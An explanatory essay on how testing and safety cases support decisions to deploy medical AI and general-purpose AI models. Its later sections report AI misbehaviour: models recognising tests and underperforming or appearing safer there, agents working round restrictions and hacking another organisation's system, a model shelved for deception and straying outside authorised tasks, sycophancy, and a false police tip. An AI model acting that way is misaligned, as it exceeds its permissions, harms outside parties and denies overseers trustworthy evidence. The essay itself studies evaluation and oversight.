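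A failure often justifies holding a product back while someone investigates, but it doesn't always justify rejecting the product. The test oracle may have marked a correct output as a failure, or the fault may surface only once in 5,000 years. The alternative to the product may also be worse. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk if human surgeons fail more often.

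### Two devices with the same score

A tester runs two hypothetical triage products, A and B, on the same 300 stored scans. Both products flag exactly the same scans, catching 90% of the bleeds.

B's code drops the oldest scans without analyzing them when more than 20 are waiting, and they stay in the radiologists' queue looking like any other unflagged scan. The tester fed in the scans one at a time, so this never happened in the test. At a hospital with 1,000 bleeds a year, suppose B drops the scans of 50 of these patients, all on the busiest nights. A flags 900 bleeds over the year and B flags 855. The 45 patients who lose their early reading are those who would have waited longest.

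Running the same test on 300,000 stored scans would not distinguish the two products. An engineer who thought of the problem could find it in minutes by sending 50 scans at once. But for any finite list of tests, one can describe another device that passes them all and fails somewhere else. Most of these imaginary devices are far-fetched, and engineers can dismiss them because they know how the real product works. For example, someone who has read B's code knows about the time limit without running any test.

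### Safety cases

A safety case combines test results with this other knowledge in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that the idea later spread to aircraft, railways, cars and health care.

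For the bleed software, a much shortened version might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software flags at least 85% of bleeds on this hospital's scans | A test on local scans |
| It analyzes every scan it receives, even on busy nights | A review of the code and a test with 50 scans at once |
| A missed bleed causes a limited delay at worst | A rule that radiologists read every emergency scan within an hour |
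| Staff will notice if the software gets worse | A log of unanalyzed scans, a monthly comparison with radiologists' reports and a named person who can switch the software off |

Only the first claim depends mainly on an ordinary accuracy test. The second would expose product B. The third limits the harm if the first two are wrong, and the fourth covers changes after installation.

Engineers build the argument by listing hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, and then removing each one or making it less likely or less severe. Someone with the authority to do so must accept the remaining risk. In the UK, the usual standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop reducing it when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

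Feakins and colleagues stress that this work should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. They criticize many proposed safety cases for advanced AI because they concentrate on tests at release. They contrast this with aviation, where engineering decisions throughout development make an aircraft safe, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other kinds of evidence that developers of general-purpose AI can use: expert judgment, comparisons with a human or an existing system, and explanations of how a model produces its behavior.

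#### Objections to safety cases

The most damaging example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire after refueling in the air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a recent safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance* quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, as writing that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

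Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was an argument from a passed test, and it failed on at least two of the six premises. In a later speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he described aging aircraft that were getting harder to maintain and flying more often. There had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but nobody had treated them as warnings.

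Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also connects this problem with the Nimrod. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that developers search for reasons why their argument might be wrong, and record each one and how it was resolved. This should help, as long as some of the people searching don't need the product to succeed.

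Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, a claim Wilkinson singles out in a review of Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. On its own, the comparison is weak evidence, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation and governments may demand safety cases where accidents are most likely.

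In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the money and effort that could go to other safety work. They consider this a threat to the method's legitimacy, but note that most other safety activities have the same problem.

A safety case also can't turn several weak pieces of evidence into strong proof. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that combining a good development record with a long test without failures increases confidence, but not dramatically. NASA (2016) found that proposed methods for computing an overall confidence score for a safety argument can give implausible results. The bleed software's safety case is more useful without such a score, because a reviewer can see that the third claim depends on radiologists reading every emergency scan within an hour and can check whether they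 do.

The main alternative to a safety case is a fixed set of requirements, which is closer to FDA's special controls. Fixed requirements are easier to check and harder to argue around, but they cover only the hazards their writers foresaw. A safety case can address a hazard specific to one product or hospital, if its author is competent and a skeptical reviewer has time to read it. A small hospital without a safety engineer would probably benefit more from a short checklist that included running 50 scans at once than from a safety case.

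## Whether the medical record carries over to general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, include the language models behind chatbots and the agents that use these models to carry out work on a computer. Developers test these systems before release and base the decision to release them partly on the results, usually without needing a regulator's permission. Most of the weaknesses of medical AI testing also affect these tests, and some are worse. But developers can see much more of what their systems do after release than the maker of bleed software can.

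### Shared weaknesses

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It gives three causes. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) fail to measure the ability they are meant to, for example because a model can find the right multiple-choice answer through a shortcut. Benchmark scores also leave out how people will use the system and what will happen as a result. Finally, testers can't foresee every way a system might fail.

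In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Similarly, the eye disease networks performed equally well on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a new one.

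Selective reporting is also a problem in both fields. AI developers keep private much of what they know about what went wrong during development and how their models scored on internal tests. FDA reviewers see test reports that the public doesn't, but general-purpose AI often has no equivalent reviewer. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

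An outside review can draw on evidence that a developer leaves out of its public reports. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what their developers intend. METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

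METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor needs a new argument that it is safe. Frequent new versions are a problem for hospitals too, but an update to software that detects bleeds rarely gives it new abilities.

### No fixed intended use

A company that makes software to detect bleeds can list the kinds of bleed a hospital sees and weight its test results by how common each kind is, but nobody can list all the kinds of request a chatbot will get when people bring it questions about contracts, homework and chest pain.

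A developer can instead draw its test cases from real work. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a better test than a set of exam questions, and it resembles running two versions of bleed-detection software on stored scans. But OpenAI's internal tasks may differ from what customers ask for, and the result only compares the model with an older one.

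Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. If 54,000 independent tasks produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At a hypothetical 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 550 failures a day.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), argues that such figures can't support broad conclusions about alignment because they come from mundane tasks. This is right about rare behavior in unusual, high-stakes situations. But the commentary is too dismissive of the results as evidence about mundane tasks, which make up most of what people ask a coding agent to do.

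Some users of general-purpose AI also look for failures on purpose. Patients don't try to fool software that detects brain bleeds, but people can sometimes get harmful answers from a language model by rephrasing a request, so the failure rate on typical requests is a poor guide to what a determined user can get. Developers therefore use red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may not be low even when a red team finds no problems, especially if the team had limited access or time.

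Agents also lack the protection that triage software gets from the radiologist who reads every scan. An agent may send a message or delete a file before anyone looks at its work.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

A language model, unlike a fixed imaging network, reads its instructions and surroundings, which may reveal that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that leading models can already tell with high reliability when they are being tested. Some models also reason about how to respond strategically, and may, for example, deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities or appear safer than they are.

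A clean test result is much less informative when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 of them without a failure. If it recognizes 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, only the other 60 can reveal the problem, and its chance of a clean result rises to 55%. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, so can't correct for it.

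AI models' ability to recognize tests appears to be a growing problem. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But according to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the new model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. Similar scores are hard to interpret if one model recognizes the tests more often than the other.

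A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would outside one. It may, for example, recognize an artificial scenario simply because the scenario is badly written. Tests that a model recognizes can still be informative, as reader studies are, but developers also need evidence from ordinary work.

One response is to make tests more realistic, but realistic tests of agents can do harm. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes them safer but less like real use.

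Meta disclosed a similar incident in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article reproduced on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A model in development had hacked another organization's system after an independent testing company's misconfiguration gave the model internet access. Testing bleed-detection software on stored scans carries no comparable danger.

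### A model that failed its tests

Pre-release tests can still stop a bad product. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

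Testing of GPT-6.1 worked as a screen, as FDA's review does when the agency puts a submission on hold. It found a fault that OpenAI considered serious, and the company shelved the planned release as a result. The case doesn't show how many faulty models would pass the same tests. A failed test is stronger evidence of a fault than a passed test is that there is none, so the decision to shelve the model was better supported than a decision to release it would have been.

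OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. A company that can hold back a model can also lower its standard when a competitor is ahead, and outsiders might not notice. Medical device makers can't lower the standard as easily, because the FDA decides whether their results are good enough.

Some risks of general-purpose AI arise before release. In August, OpenAI said after internal tests that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28, after setting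 new requirements. A test at release would come too late for these risks. Device law has little need for controls before release, because unreleased bleed-detection software can't hurt anyone.

### Faults found after release

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, and the withdrawal took about a day.

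As with computer-aided detection for mammograms, the tests did not measure what mattered, but the correction took days instead of years. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could replace the model for all users at once. The Cleveland hospital could not return to its older calcium software nearly as easily.

A developer can withdraw a faulty model quickly only if it detects the fault quickly. Excessive flattery is easy to spot, and users complained publicly within days. A model that gave slightly worse advice about drug doses might draw no complaints, because the people asking wouldn't know the right answer. The developer would have the conversations but not the patients' later diagnoses, so it would face much the same problem as the maker of bleed software.

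Even an agent's visible actions can go unnoticed unless a person or another program checks the logs for the right thing. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site's operators treated it as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

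A developer can't always withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't recall it. The maker of faulty medical software can at least contact the hospitals that bought it. Many products in different industries may also depend on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect many products at once.

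### An FDA for AI

Several people have proposed licensing AI roughly as FDA authorizes drugs and devices. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended in *Safe before sale* that developers be required to prove to a regulator, at several stages, that their foundation models are safe.

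In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing AI would become hard to enforce as training got cheaper, and would concentrate the market in a few companies whose flaws would then affect everyone.

The FDA's experience supports part of each side's case. FDA reviewers can demand better tests and refuse permission, which METR could not do with Anthropic. An AI agency with those powers could catch inadequate tests before a model's release, even if a license proved little about how the model would behave afterward.

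People who want an FDA for AI usually imagine something like drug trials or premarket approval, but nearly all AI medical devices came through the 510(k) route. An agency with limited staff and a new model to review every few weeks would be tempted to take a similar shortcut and ask whether each model was about as safe as the last. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol could easily serve as evidence of this. Without fixed minimum standards, small declines in safety could add up from model to model, as they can along a chain of device clearances.

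Critics also worry that licensing would block useful products, and the medical evidence on this is mixed. MedTech Dive reports that many companies limit their generative AI tools to administrative work and other tasks that don't need FDA review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the publication. But people still get medical help from products that the FDA doesn't review. In one survey, nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

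This suggests that strict rules for products sold as medical can push both companies and patients toward products that aren't. If models were licensed by capability, a developer couldn't avoid the licensing requirement by changing the label. But the licensing agency would have to judge a model for all its uses at once, which is harder than anything FDA does for bleed-detection software.

### Generative AI medical devices

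Software that uses generative AI for a stated medical purpose belongs to both fields. FDA reviews it for an intended use, but its possible inputs and outputs are too varied to test one by one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had not yet authorized any such device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception, an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk to patients. A fixed protocol limits what the product can do, which may be why FDA doesn't count it as generative.

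In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper setting out its early thinking on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. A summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), says formal policy could be months or years away.

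FDA's main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. A device would first go through benchmarks that test, for example, whether it recognizes emergencies, stays within its intended use and answers consistently when a question is reworded. Agents would also have to show that they stop for human approval before taking an irreversible action.

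The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five options from the paper:

| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device runs on stored information from real patients |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on live cases, but its output stays hidden from the people giving care |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play patients |
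| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow what happens when people use it, sometimes in a randomized trial |

FDA would ask for more evidence about riskier devices, judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to go to the emergency department for chest pain would count as high-risk even though it is only information.

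The comparison with doctors is useful but can mislead. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer the hard questions can nearly always do the easy things too. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A high exam score is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a medical student's. The FDA seems to recognize this, since it would require confirmation as well as benchmarks.

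#### Less evidence before sale, more afterward

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA, strongly favors this. It argues that a study before launch covers one version of a device and one group of patients, while monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. A pilot program called TEMPO already lets some companies try a version of this exchange. They don't need authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

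The argument is sound only if the monitoring finds errors, and incident reports reveal very few. The paper's suggestions include having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, which would not depend on anyone noticing and reporting a mistake. With that requirement, the exchange could be a good one for low-risk products, but not for a device that could cause serious harm before the sample was large enough to reveal the problem.

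Monitoring would also have to cover changes the device maker didn't make. Many of these products will run on another company's foundation model, and an update to that model could change the device's behavior, as the mammography machine upgrade did in Scotland. A change control plan helps only if the device maker knows about the update. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

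#### Software that drafts radiology reports

The products closest to the rest of radiology AI are programs that draft reports for the radiologist to edit and sign. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays, received FDA's breakthrough designation in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's drafting software has the same designation, which is not permission to sell. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, describes the software as investigational and says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. The other 84% have not necessarily failed, because many may still be in development.

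Harrison.ai also says that in a pilot reader study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in 49% less time. In a separate internal test covering 14 kinds of finding, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist had missed when working alone. The company says it has processed more than 16 million studies with no reported serious incidents, but errors by radiology software are rarely reported.

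The first two results are promising, but neither shows how often a draft was wrong or how often radiologists corrected it. Reporting time may have halved because radiologists typed less or because they spent less time looking at the images. A reader study could distinguish these explanations by planting errors in some drafts, as the Cologne experiment did with mammogram ratings, and counting how many remained in the signed reports.
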